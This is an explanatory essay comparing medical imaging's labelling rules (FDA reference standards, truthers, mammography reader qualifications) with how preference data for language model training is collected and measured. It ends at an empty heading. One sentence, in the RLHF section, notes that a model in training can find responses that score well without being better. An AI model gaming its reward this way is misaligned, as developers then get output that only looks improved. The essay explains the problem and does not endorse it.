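# What medical imaging's labelling protocols could teach preference data collection for language models

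## How medical images and model responses get their labels

A label is a judgment about a case, used to train a machine or to score a person or machine in a study. In medical imaging, the case is a scan or photograph, and the label might record whether it shows a tumour. In language model training, the case is often a prompt with two responses, and the label records which response is better. Neither field has a cheap way to settle such questions without human judgment, so both pay people to decide, and capable people often give different answers about the same case. The two fields handle this disagreement differently. Companies that sell image-reading software in the United States answer to a regulator that has written expectations for labels, whereas companies that train language models mostly set their own rules and publish few of them.

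### One retinal photograph

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, and clinics photograph the back of the eye to catch the damage early. Suppose a company building software to read these photographs needs a trustworthy grade for one of them. Three ophthalmologists grade the image without seeing one another's answers or the software's output. They use a five-step scale that runs from no disease through mild, moderate and severe to proliferative disease, in which fragile new vessels grow. Two choose moderate. The third sees only the tiny bulges in the vessel walls that define the mild grade, and chooses mild. The difference matters to the patient because many screening programmes refer people to a specialist for moderate disease but not for mild.

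The company now has three readings and needs one label. It could take the majority answer, send the image to a senior specialist, or have the three graders review it together until they agree. Each method produces a single label, say "moderate", which becomes the reference standard against which the company scores its software. Many people call this label the ground truth, though here it is a combination of opinions.

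Truthers are clinicians whose readings help set the reference standard, and readers are clinicians whose performance a study measures against it, for example with and without the software's help. A doctor who filled both roles in the same study would be measured partly against their own opinion.

### What the FDA asks about the process

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) covers computer-assisted detection in radiology, but not retinal photographs. This software marks parts of an image that may show an abnormality so that a clinician looks there. Where clinicians' opinions set the reference standard, the FDA recommends that the company behind the device report how many clinicians took part, their qualifications and experience, the instructions they received, the patient information they used and any specific criteria they applied. The company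 should also explain how it combined their readings and handled inconsistencies between them. The clinicians who set the reference standard should not also serve as readers in the study that tests the device.

Here the FDA mostly asks for disclosure. It sets no minimum number of truthers and does not prescribe how to combine their judgments. A sponsor can propose one truther or five, but should expect to defend the choice.

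FDA guidance is not binding. The word "should" in it marks a suggestion, and a sponsor may take another route. Special controls, which are legal conditions attached to a type of device, are binding. The FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), a final order, moved software that looks for breast cancer on mammograms, breast lesions on ultrasound, and lung nodules and tooth decay on X-rays into the middle of three risk classes. A maker of such software must notify the FDA before selling it and meet the controls. The maker must describe in detail the test methods and datasets it fixed in advance, and show that the device improves readers' performance in the patients it is meant for. The test set must also include enough cases from important subgroups to characterize performance in each.

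A sponsor may lawfully ignore the guidance but has good reason to follow it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), an alternative approach still has to satisfy the underlying law, and FDA employees may depart from guidance only with appropriate justification and a supervisor's agreement. A sponsor who follows the guidance therefore knows roughly what the reviewer will look for. In 2020 one commenter told ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure, that in their experience agency staff take this rule seriously. The FDA says the guidance is meant to make review consistent and efficient, and efficiency matters to a company with a product waiting. A sponsor can also send its protocol to the agency before the study starts, and so learn that a panel of truthers looks too small while it is still easy to enlarge.

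### One preference pair

Language models learn from human comparisons mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method relies on comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two candidate answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A preference pair is one prompt with two responses and a label marking the better one. The people who supply these labels are called annotators.

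*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip maker Nvidia built a dataset of 40,476 samples. The prompts come from a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and two different language models each write a response to each prompt. Three to five annotators then judge the pair independently. Each chooses a number from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), excluding zero, or marks both responses as invalid. Each also explains the choice in a sentence or two. Annotators may search the web but may not consult a language model.

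If four annotators answer 2, 2, 1 and −2, the procedure keeps the three answers that agree most, averages them to 1.67 and rounds to 2, which means that response 2 is better. The fourth annotator, who preferred response 1, has no effect on the result. Wang and colleagues drop a pair if any annotator calls both responses invalid or if the three closest answers span more than two points. They keep pairs that average out to a tie in the public release but do not train the reward model on them. The annotators never meet. Some of the procedures above re-examine a retinal photograph when graders disagree, whereas this one removes an answer or the whole pair.

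The surviving pairs train a reward model. This is usually a language model whose final layer the developers have replaced, so that it reads a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, the reward. To connect rewards to choices, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of the two responses. If A's reward is 2.0 and B's is 1.0, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so about 73 annotators in 100 should pick A. A gap of 3 gives 0.95, and a gap of zero gives 0.5. The formula uses only the gap, so a reward of 2.0 has no meaning on its own, and rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73.

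Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the annotators' choice. If the model scores response A higher than response B by 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the label also favours A and 1.31 when it favours B. A mistaken label therefore produces the largest penalties when the model had ranked the pair correctly.

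The formula can also be used to estimate the gap in quality from annotators' choices. If three in four prefer A, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. This is harmless if the fourth annotator made a mistake. But Liu and colleagues point out that the standard model assumes everyone shares one underlying set of preferences. If two groups have a lasting disagreement and split 60 to 40, the formula gives a small difference in quality, about 0.4, the same as if everyone had found the choice close.

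In the last stage the language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. They need it because the reward model is only an approximation, and a language model in training can find responses that score well without being any better. (Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model on the pairs directly. They depend on the labels just as much.)

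### Where preference labels come from in 2026

The early public datasets relied on crowdworkers or volunteers, with limited quality control. By 2026, professional workforces were producing the data for the most popular models, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; current version November 2026). Developers commonly buy the data from vendors, who recruit and manage the annotators. Lambert describes a smaller contract as lasting six weeks and costing about $500,000, with weekly deliveries, and warns buyers to expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones.

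Labelling responses on difficult subjects requires specialists. For their dataset, Wang and colleagues required annotators to have a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency in the language for multilingual prompts. Users also supply labels, often without thinking of it as labelling, when they pick the better of two chatbot replies or press a thumbs-down button.

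Developers are giving a growing share of the labelling to AI judges, which are language models prompted to compare responses. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI judgment costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human data as noisy but low in bias, and AI data as consistent but with systematic errors that pass into the trained model. Nobody outside the leading companies knows what mix of human and AI data they use.

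Written rubrics are the most recent of these sources to spread. A rubric lists criteria for one prompt, such as "includes exactly five artifacts", and a judge, often an AI, checks a response against each. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names rubrics and pairwise preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision in subjects where nobody can verify an answer mechanically.

A single dataset can also combine labels from different sources. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) drew on public preference collections, including human labels from Wang and colleagues and a set of programs into which its makers had deliberately introduced bugs. The researchers had a large language model judge every pair afresh and discarded those where its verdict contradicted the existing label. This removes some mistaken labels, but also cases that people got right and the model got wrong. Without further reading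 of the disputed pairs, the number of each is unknown.

A medical sponsor would have to account for such a filter to a reviewer. For preference data, the buyer has the strongest reason to check. The purchase Lambert describes involves a developer, a vendor and a contract, but no outside examiner. Lambert also calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and reports that no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders therefore cannot compare a model's behaviour with the instructions its annotators received. Coyne (2026) found in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that even when developers publish technical reports, they often give only partial reasons, or none, for their choices about annotators.

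Part of the explanation is that labels serve different purposes in the two industries. A device maker has to support a claim about a product before selling it, and the reference standard is part of the evidence. A preference dataset helps train a model, but it doesn't support a specific claim that a regulator must accept before a sale. Companies also regard good human data as a competitive advantage, which gives them a commercial reason to keep it private.

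### Measuring a reward model

Whether better labelling would help depends on how it affects reward-model fidelity, or how closely a reward model's scores match the judgments they stand for, on both new and familiar responses. Researchers most often measure accuracy on held-out pairs, which is how often the model gives the higher score to the response labelled as better in pairs it never trained on. Guessing would get half of them right.

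Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gap between two responses' rewards. Multiplying every reward by three leaves accuracy unchanged, but raises a predicted 73% chance that annotators prefer response A to 95%. Calibration does change. A reward model is well calibrated if, among all the pairs where it gives A a 73% chance, annotators prefer A about 73% of the time. Checking this properly requires several independent answers per pair, or a great many pairs, because one answer can't show whether the choice was close.

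For the third measure, researchers use the reward model to pick the best of several responses, or to train a language model, and then judge the quality of the output. Wang and colleagues trained the same starting model with three reward models: one built on their English data, one on their multilingual data, and an older one. RM-Bench and JudgeBench measure a reward model's accuracy, while Arena Hard measures the language model trained with it. The starting model scored 62.4 on Arena Hard.

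| Reward model | RM-Bench accuracy | JudgeBench accuracy | Arena Hard score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79.9% | 73.7% | 87.0 |
| Multilingual | 82.4% | 69.4% | 69.8 |
| Older model | 70.7% | 66.9% | 80.7 |

The reward model with the best RM-Bench accuracy produced the weakest of the three language models, and the one that came last on both accuracy tests produced the second best. The comparison is imperfect because the training prompts differed between runs and an AI judge scores Arena Hard. Length also affected the English reward model much more. Its accuracy on concise pairs fell from 84.6% to 59.8% when the worse response was longer, while the multilingual model's fell from 84.7% to 78.3%. If the AI judge also scores longer responses higher, this shared bias may explain part of the English model's lead. Even so, a labelling practice that raises held-out accuracy has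 not yet been shown to improve the model people use.

### Measuring agreement between people

Both fields judge the labels themselves largely by how well people agree. Raw agreement, the share of cases on which two people give the same answer, flatters them when one answer is common. Two annotators who each say "acceptable" 95% of the time, at random and without looking, will agree on about 90% of cases. Cohen's kappa discounts this:

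kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two people would agree if each gave every answer as often as they actually did, but assigned the answers to cases at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement equal to chance. Weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it can handle any number of annotators, missing answers and different kinds of scale. The intraclass correlation applies to numerical scores and estimates the share of their variation that comes from real differences between the cases rather than differences between the people scoring them.

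A high agreement score is hard to interpret without knowing which labels it was calculated from. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, which they attribute partly to careful recruitment and partly to removing outlying answers and samples with large disagreements. The score therefore describes the consistency of the finished dataset and cannot show how much the annotators agreed before those removals.

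A low kappa can mislead as well. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether AI assistants apply a user's remembered preferences at the right times. Two annotators checked its material, including whether each request sounded natural and answerable in its situation. Of 400 situations, one annotator accepted 397 and the other 394. Their rejections did not overlap, so they disagreed on nine situations and agreed on 391, or 97.75%. Chance agreement, calculated from the two acceptance rates, is 97.77%. Kappa's numerator is therefore slightly negative and its denominator is tiny, which gives a kappa of −0.010.

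Taken alone, that number suggests that the two annotators answered at random, while their 97.75% raw agreement suggests near-perfect reliability. They agreed that almost everything was fine and never agreed on an exception. On whether the preference should apply in a given situation, the same two people agreed 99.25% of the time, only a point and a half more, but kappa was 0.985. That question was designed so that about half of the answers would be yes, which put chance agreement near 50% and allowed kappa to reflect how much they agreed. When they judged which candidate replies were acceptable, raw agreement dropped to 87.72%, but kappa was still a respectable 0.728.

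One answer normally far outnumbers the others in the work where labels matter most. Few people who attend a screening clinic have serious disease, and a well-trained language model seldom does something seriously harmful. For such data, it is useful to publish kappa alongside how many times each annotator gave each answer and how often they agreed on the rare one. Lu and colleagues' two annotators agreed on the rare answer in none of nine cases.

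## What a label is meant to record

Choosing qualified experts, comparing their readings and settling their disagreements can all bring a medical label closer to the truth about a patient. These practices help only if the label can be right or wrong. Whether a lung has collapsed, for example, doesn't depend on what three radiologists think of the X-ray. It is much less clear what a better procedure would bring the label closer to when three annotators choose between two poems. Before borrowing a medical practice, a developer therefore needs to ask how a particular preference label could be wrong.

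### Where medical reference standards come from

The FDA's guidance lists five sources for a reference standard: the output of another device, such as a CT scan that checks what an X-ray seemed to show; an established clinical test, such as a biopsy or a laboratory result; follow-up imaging; some other follow-up examination; and clinicians' interpretation of the case. Clinicians who look only at the original image add skill but, unlike the other four sources, no new information about the patient.

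All of these sources produce some wrong labels. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* points out that a biopsy can miss the diseased tissue. A patient whom doctors pronounce healthy and never examine again may have been ill all along. When a study tests a device against labels that are wrong for some patients, the measured accuracy differs from the real accuracy. The FDA calls this imperfect reference standard bias.

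The bias can make a device's measured sensitivity, the share of patients labelled sick that it flags, too low or too high. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. The truthers recognize 80 of them and wrongly diagnose 50 of the 900 healthy patients. A device flags 90% of the sick patients and 10% of the healthy ones, and its mistakes are independent of the truthers'. Of the 130 patients the truthers call sick, the device flags 77 (72 who are sick and 5 who are not), so its measured sensitivity is 59% instead of 90%. A device that copied the truthers' answers exactly would score 100%, although it would find only 80% of the sick patients.

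*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* also describes this general pattern. Errors in the reference labels commonly make a classifier look worse than it is if they are unrelated to the classifier's own errors, and better than it is if the two are strongly correlated. Correlated errors are likely when the people who set the reference labels examine the same image as the software.

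Dentistry has unusually good evidence on this because researchers have compared X-rays with tissue. Apical periodontitis is an inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In human cadaver jaws, a single digital X-ray revealed 27% of the cases that tissue samples confirmed, while a three-dimensional scan called cone-beam CT revealed 89%. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) examined 44 studies of software that looks for the disease. In 33 of them, the labels came from people reading the same images as the software. Only six studies checked for existing disease against an independent source, a CT scan in five and tissue in one.

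Two studies tested the same commercial product family against different reference standards. Its sensitivity was 92.3% when two people's readings of the same X-rays set the standard, and 47.9% when two specialists set it from CT scans. The studies also differed in size and patients, so the reference standard may explain only part of the gap.

Alkhattab and Bokhary also calculate what a high score could mean if software simply learned to imitate its truthers. Suppose the truthers see 27% of the disease, and the software scores 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity against their labels. It then finds 90% of the cases they saw and flags, by accident, 2% of the cases they missed:

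0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73 ≈ 0.26

Software with a reported sensitivity of 90% would find about a quarter of the disease. Real software might do better, by picking up signs that people overlook, or slightly worse, by missing everything they miss. Hiding the software's output from the truthers or hiring more of them would not help, because nobody can label what the X-ray doesn't show. Preference data has the same weakness, since five annotators who cannot run the code they are comparing may all prefer the tidier version even if it crashes.

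The same labels would still be adequate for a more modest claim. If a company says only that its software marks the dark areas an expert would mark on an X-ray, the expert's marks are the right standard. Likewise, a preference label can accurately record which answer people liked without reliably showing which answer was correct.

Many imaging labels rest on opinion alone. The *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies* covered 186 studies of cancer-imaging software and found that half used a definitive standard such as tissue analysis or follow-up. Only 3% explained why they had chosen their standard, as the FDA asks sponsors to do. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021), six radiologists labelled 1,100 chest X-rays, and the study judged ways of combining their opinions by how reproducible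 the labels were. Reproducible labels can still be wrong, as the dental X-rays show. A later CT scan could show that the radiologists were wrong about a collapsed lung, but no later test could show that someone was wrong to prefer one poem over another.

Some medical labels depend partly on convention and partly on fact. Specialists defined "moderate" diabetic eye disease and could have drawn its boundary elsewhere, but a grader can still be wrong about whether a photograph fits the definition. Much of the annotation for language models is similar, except that annotators apply a company's guidelines instead of a grading scale.

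### What annotators are for

Coyne distinguishes three roles an annotator might have. Under the extension model, annotators stand in for the designers and answer as the designers would if they had time to look at every case. Under the evidence model, annotators tell the designers something they don't already know, either a fact, such as whether a claim is true, or what a community thinks, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. Under the authority model, annotators represent the public, and their decision counts because of who they are, much as a legislature's does.

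Each role leads to different hiring and different statistics. The table treats the two kinds of evidence separately because they have almost opposite requirements.

| Annotator's role | Whom to hire | Is agreement a sign of quality? | How to combine votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who answer as the designers would | Yes, above all agreement with the designers | One answer, which the designers may overrule |
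| Give evidence about a fact | People with the relevant knowledge | Usually | One answer, often the majority's |
| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample of the community | No | Keep the percentages |
| Decide on the public's behalf | A random, representative group | No | By a rule people can accept as fair |

Majority voting is most justified when the question has a factual answer. If three annotators judge independently and each is right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. This calculation fails if the annotators tend to make the same mistakes, and it doesn't apply if none of them can be right or wrong. When the question is what a community thinks, the label should record how opinion divides. If 60% of people find a joke offensive, the correct label is 60%, and annotators who don't find it offensive haven't made a mistake.

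Authority is harder to express as a formula. Majority rule is the usual starting point, and Coyne notes that losers accept it more easily when there are many votes on different issues, because they sometimes win. A group that loses every time has less reason to accept the result. The annotators' authority also depends on the company agreeing to be bound by their decisions.

Existing projects have used all three models. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, to their own preferences, and they screened applicants for the labelling work partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. Coyne classes this as the extension model. That same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not filter them by agreement, which is closer to the evidence model. Coyne's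 example of the authority model is jury learning, in which a developer decides which groups' votes count and in what proportion.

A project runs into trouble when it mixes the roles. If a company recruits a representative panel and then dismisses the members who disagree with its staff, the panel is no longer representative. Vague instructions can cause similar problems. If annotators are told to check that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", one might apply company policy, another their own conscience, and a third their guess about what most people think. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. The wording is easy to make clearer, for example by asking "Which best fits company policy?" or "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?", depending on which judgment the project needs.

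The roles are sometimes compatible. If the designers only want the true answer, annotators best extend the designers' judgment by finding it, and the company should hire knowledgeable people. But a company contradicts itself if it gives annotators authority and then overrules them whenever it disagrees. Coyne worries that some companies could present their data as the public's verdict while keeping most of the control, and so appear less responsible for harm than they are.

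### A dose, a refusal and a long answer

Suppose a user asks for the most paracetamol a healthy adult may take in a day. One response gives the standard limit of four grams. The other says eight, but has a warmer tone and better formatting. The label should record which response gives the correct dose, even if four of five crowdworkers prefer the wrong one. The developer should therefore hire pharmacists and let them consult a reference book. Nearly everything in medical imaging's approach to labelling applies here, including a senior pharmacist to settle disputes and a source of truth independent of the annotators.

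In a second conversation, a user locked out of a flat asks how to pick the lock. The developer's policy allows general explanations of how locks work but forbids step-by-step instructions. One response refuses to discuss the subject, and the other explains the mechanism and recommends a locksmith. Annotators should prefer the explanation because it complies with the policy and is more useful than the refusal. To judge this, they need to know the policy, and the developer can test them on cases its own staff have labelled. If annotators keep disagreeing about such requests, the policy is probably unclear, and its author can settle the matter by rewriting it. The author's role resembles that of the senior specialist who arbitrates between radiologists, except that rewriting the policy can change which label is correct, whereas the specialist cannot change whether a tumour exists.

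Whether the policy is good is a separate question, which Coyne would sometimes have other people decide. On politically contested matters, such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer, Coyne recommends the authority model. Who won is a matter of fact, but refusing to state it also raises a question of democratic legitimacy.

The third pair comes from a public dataset, where someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response went through the considerations in 356 words, and the other used 53 words to say that it depends on the recipient. Annotators disagreed about which was better. Both answers are reasonable, so there is no error for a senior annotator to find. Coyne puts style mainly under extension, because a company has a legitimate interest in the style of its product's responses. A developer with a house style can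 therefore apply it, but one that wants to know what users like should sample users and record how their preferences divide. Asking a panel to argue until everyone agrees would produce a single label but no information about users outside the panel.

Real pairs often combine these questions. The response with the wrong dose might also be the shorter one, and a single overall vote wouldn't show which difference the annotator was responding to. Coyne mainly recommends dividing the judgment into parts, such as accuracy, offensiveness and style, and giving each part its own annotators, instructions and voting rule. This costs more, and somebody still has to decide how much weight to give accuracy and style when combining the scores. Coyne accepts this, but points out that a single overall vote also combines them, using weights that nobody chose.

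### Why annotators disagree

How much this matters depends on what annotators disagree about. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two collections of preference pairs. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, an earlier Nvidia dataset, has about 12,000 with three to five each. The public version of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with the most disagreement, so the researchers obtained the individual answers and put those pairs back. Leaving aside pairs on which annotators had at most slight preferences, they found opposing choices in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

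They then read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by cause. A disagreement could have several causes, so the percentages overlap. The right-hand column adds what an adjudicator would need to settle each kind.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% | A house style, if there is one |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% | A house style, if there is one |
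| Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% | Knowing what the user meant |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% | Checking the facts or running the code |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% | Nothing outside the annotators' own taste |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% | Knowing the user's background |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% | A written policy |

Adjudication works best when annotators disagree because one of them missed an error, such as a false statement, since pointing it out could end the dispute. But two annotators who both see the error may still disagree about how much it matters in an otherwise good answer. A fact-checker can establish that a date is wrong, but not that the wrong date matters more than a clear explanation.

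Underspecified prompts are a different problem. When a user typed "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one model described itself as a database and the other displayed a command prompt and waited. The user presumably wanted one of these, but the data doesn't record which. An adjudicator can recognize that both readings are valid and mark the pair as ambiguous, but can only guess which the user intended. A radiologist who lacks the patient's history has a similar problem, and in both cases the remedy is to collect the missing information. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) also treats ambiguity and disagreement as separate problems with separate remedies, and reserves deliberation for disagreement.

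Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes, with more than 75% influenced by factors such as length, technical level or an unclear prompt. This is good evidence against treating every minority vote as an error, but weaker evidence about how much adjudication could achieve, because two responses that differ in length may also contain a false statement that decided someone's vote. Classifying the disagreements also took judgment, and three of the researchers working independently reached a kappa of 0.59 on one dataset and 0.58 on the other. They classified no more than 150 disagreements per dataset, so each percentage could be off by several points. Still, errors played a part in up to a quarter of the disagreements, and developers have good reason to adjudicate those, as medicine does.

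### Three psychiatrists

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether disagreement about values extends beyond matters of taste to experts judging a serious subject, mental health. They wrote prompts from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and varied how severe each problem was and how openly the user described it. Four language models produced 90 responses each, 360 in all.

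Three certified psychiatrists rated every response without knowing which model had written it. They gave scores from 1 to 5 on eight factors: the severity and likelihood of harm, correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, practical usefulness, and whether the response was clear about the limits of an AI's role. Before rating, they spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and discussing practice cases. After the ratings were done, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes.

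Agreement was poor on every factor. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.087 for the AI's limits to 0.295 for active listening, and researchers commonly treat anything below 0.40 as poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the figures to between 0.223 and 0.556, which is more reliable than one person's rating but still not very reliable.

The psychiatrists disagreed a good deal on every subject, and most on some where a mistake could be fatal. The spread of their scores on the five-point scale was 0.598 points for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, against 0.461 for ADHD. The spread was marginally wider, at 0.602, for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be chance, but it is fairly small, at about a seventh of a point.

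In the interviews, each psychiatrist described a different idea of good care. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and tended to approve those that couldn't. B cared most about whether the person would keep talking and later seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply could fail by driving them away. C emphasized culture and circumstances, and thought an AI that knows nothing about a user's life should state its limits plainly.

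Their scores for the AI's limits show the difference most clearly. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses and told the interviewer that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. For A, it was enough that a response avoided posing as therapy and suggested professional help. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that A scored 4.

Jafari and colleagues argue that adjudication couldn't resolve this dispute. The psychiatrists had already calibrated together, and further discussion might only produce conformity. To settle it, someone would have to abandon a defensible philosophy of care. Discussion also only helps if there is a right answer, and psychiatrist B doubted that there was one, saying "There's no blood test for a good response."

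### Would a better rubric have settled it?

One objection is that three raters and a new rubric can't show that disagreement is irreducible. With only one psychiatrist for each philosophy, we can't separate the effect of the philosophy from that of the person. C may simply be a harsh marker. Nobody rated the same response twice, so we also don't know how often each psychiatrist would have disagreed with themselves. Because the interviews came after the ratings, the psychiatrists may have been constructing reasons for scores they had given more casually.

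Part of the dispute also comes from the rubric. To score 4 for the AI's limits, a response had to state its role clearly and recommend professional care when warranted. A score of 2 was for a response that had no disclaimer and strayed into diagnosis or treatment plans. A response that recommended a doctor, made no diagnosis and never mentioned being an AI fit neither description, so A and C had to improvise, and they did so in opposite directions. One more sentence in the rubric, covering such responses, could have removed much of this disagreement.

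The harm scores are also hard to interpret. In the rubric, 5 means no foreseeable harm. C gave the highest average scores for both severity and likelihood of harm, 4.73 and 4.78, and so rated the responses safer than the other two did. Jafari and colleagues instead read these scores as showing that C saw the most harm, and treat them as part of a consistent, demanding outlook. If C used the scale as written, that outlook looks less consistent. If C reversed the scale, some of the measured disagreement is due to that mistake.

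The intraclass correlation, like kappa, can also be low because most cases are alike. All three psychiatrists' average harm scores were between 3.9 and 4.8, near the safe end of the scale, which left little real difference to detect. A consistent difference in strictness between raters also lowers the correlation, but it would matter less for preference pairs. If C always scored one point below A, both would still choose the same response from every pair. The study didn't collect such choices, so it can't show how often the psychiatrists would have chosen differently.

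A second study suggests that a detailed rubric can greatly improve agreement between raters. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, in many of which the user showed some risk of suicide. After training, three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, using a 30-item form. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, compared with 0.147 across all the psychiatrists' ratings. The rubric also covered the point on which A and C disagreed, classing failure to remind users that they are talking to an AI as suboptimal, with low potential for harm.

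Several other things made agreement more likely. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind the benchmark, and they received general feedback after each batch of 30 conversations. The chatbots' behaviour also varied more, with 31% of ratings at "best practice" and 24% at "high potential for harm", which gave the clinicians clearer differences to detect. But they were unanimous on only about 75% of the judgments. The most common disagreement between two clinicians was one choosing "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm".

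Together, the two studies make it hard to believe that no procedure can lower expert disagreement about suicide. Bentley and colleagues lowered it, or at least worked with much less of it, but their rubric did so partly by deciding the contested question in advance. In Coyne's terms, the clinicians were extending the judgment of the people who wrote the rubric. Their agreement shows that they could apply the rubric consistently, but it leaves open whether a missing reminder really is a minor fault, and C could learn to apply the rule and still think it wrong.

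Some of that dispute may be factual. B's view that a cold reply drives people away is a prediction, and so is the idea that reminders keep users from relying too heavily on a chatbot. Researchers could test both by following users for several months, much as a sponsor can wait for a patient's next scan. The results would narrow the disagreement but not necessarily end it. Frequent reminders might protect some users from dependence and put off others who have nobody else to talk to, and follow-up would not settle how to weigh one group against the other.

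Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels. They also recommend that experts declare their clinical philosophy before rating, which suggests a better test. A larger study could recruit several psychiatrists for each declared philosophy, give them a rubric without the gap, and have them rate some responses twice. If psychiatrists who share a philosophy agree with one another and differ from the rest, averaging everyone's scores would hide a real division. If they disagree with one another as much as with the rest, the problem is the raters or the rubric, and medicine's usual remedies are worth trying.

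## Selecting annotators

In medical imaging, training and practice usually determine who may judge a case, and mammography has unusually precise rules. Preference annotators need no licence, so each developer or vendor sets its own entry requirements.

### Who may read a mammogram

The US Mammography Quality Standards Act governs who may interpret mammograms for patients. According to the eCFR's *Quality standards*, the online text of the federal regulations, a doctor needs a state medical licence and either certification from a board the FDA accepts or at least three months of documented training in mammography. The doctor must also complete 60 hours of medical education in the subject, including 15 in the previous three years, and read 240 examinations under direct supervision in the six months before qualifying. (Trainee radiologists can do these readings earlier if they pass their board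 examinations at the first opportunity.)

A doctor can also lose the qualification. To keep it, they must read 960 examinations every 24 months, or about 40 a month, and complete 15 units of continuing education every 36 months. A doctor who reads too few examinations must read more under supervision, either 240 or enough to reach 960, whichever is fewer. Clinics keep records of their doctors' training and experience for inspectors.

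These requirements cover hours and examinations but don't set a minimum accuracy. When the FDA proposed them, it acknowledged in the Federal Register (1996) that no national standard or continuing competency test existed for reading mammograms, and it offered training and experience as minimum standards instead. A board examination may test accuracy, but a doctor can meet the volume requirement by reading 960 mammograms, even if they read them badly.

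Reading this many examinations can also provide little practice in recognising cancer. If five in every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, 240 screening examinations include about one case and 960 include about five. Examinations of women with symptoms would include more. Annotators who look for rare failures, such as dangerous medical advice, face a similar problem because hundreds of ordinary responses may include only one example.

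The mammography rules apply to patient care, not to labelling images for a software study, but a company that recruits practising US mammography readers as truthers knows that they have met these requirements. Clinical trial teams can also send images to a reading centre, a laboratory that grades images for many studies. According to its *50+ Years in Ocular Imaging*, the Wisconsin Reading Center has analysed retinal images for more than 300 trials since 1970. A permanent laboratory can carry experience from one study to the next, which is harder when a developer buys preference data on a six-week contract.

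### The best judges and the typical users

The FDA's guidance sets no similar thresholds for truthers and relies on the sponsor to disclose who they were and what instructions they received. It recommends that readers represent the clinicians who will use the device, because a few readers with similar training, such as colleagues from one clinic, may perform differently from the wider group of users. The sponsor should also justify the number of readers on statistical and clinical grounds. If the data come from another country, the sponsor should explain why they reflect US medical practice, including the competence of its clinicians.

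Suppose a company sells software that helps general radiologists find small growths in the lung. To test it, the company needs truthers who are likely to be right and readers who are typical of its customers. It might choose three chest specialists as truthers because they miss fewer growths. If it also chose specialists as readers, they might find almost everything without help, and the study would underestimate how much the software helps general radiologists. If it chose general radiologists as truthers, their labels would leave out the growths they commonly miss, and the study would count the software as wrong for finding them.

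Preference annotators often have to serve as both experts and ordinary users. When two responses explain how to take an antibiotic, a pharmacist is more likely to notice a wrong dose, but an ordinary user can better judge whether the explanation is easy to follow.

Imaging's division of labour solves only part of this problem. For preference data, users' opinions sometimes have to serve as the reference standard, but in imaging a reader's opinion never does, however typical the reader is. Coyne's proposal to assign separate annotators to each part of the judgment would let a developer use both pools.

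### Tests and credentials

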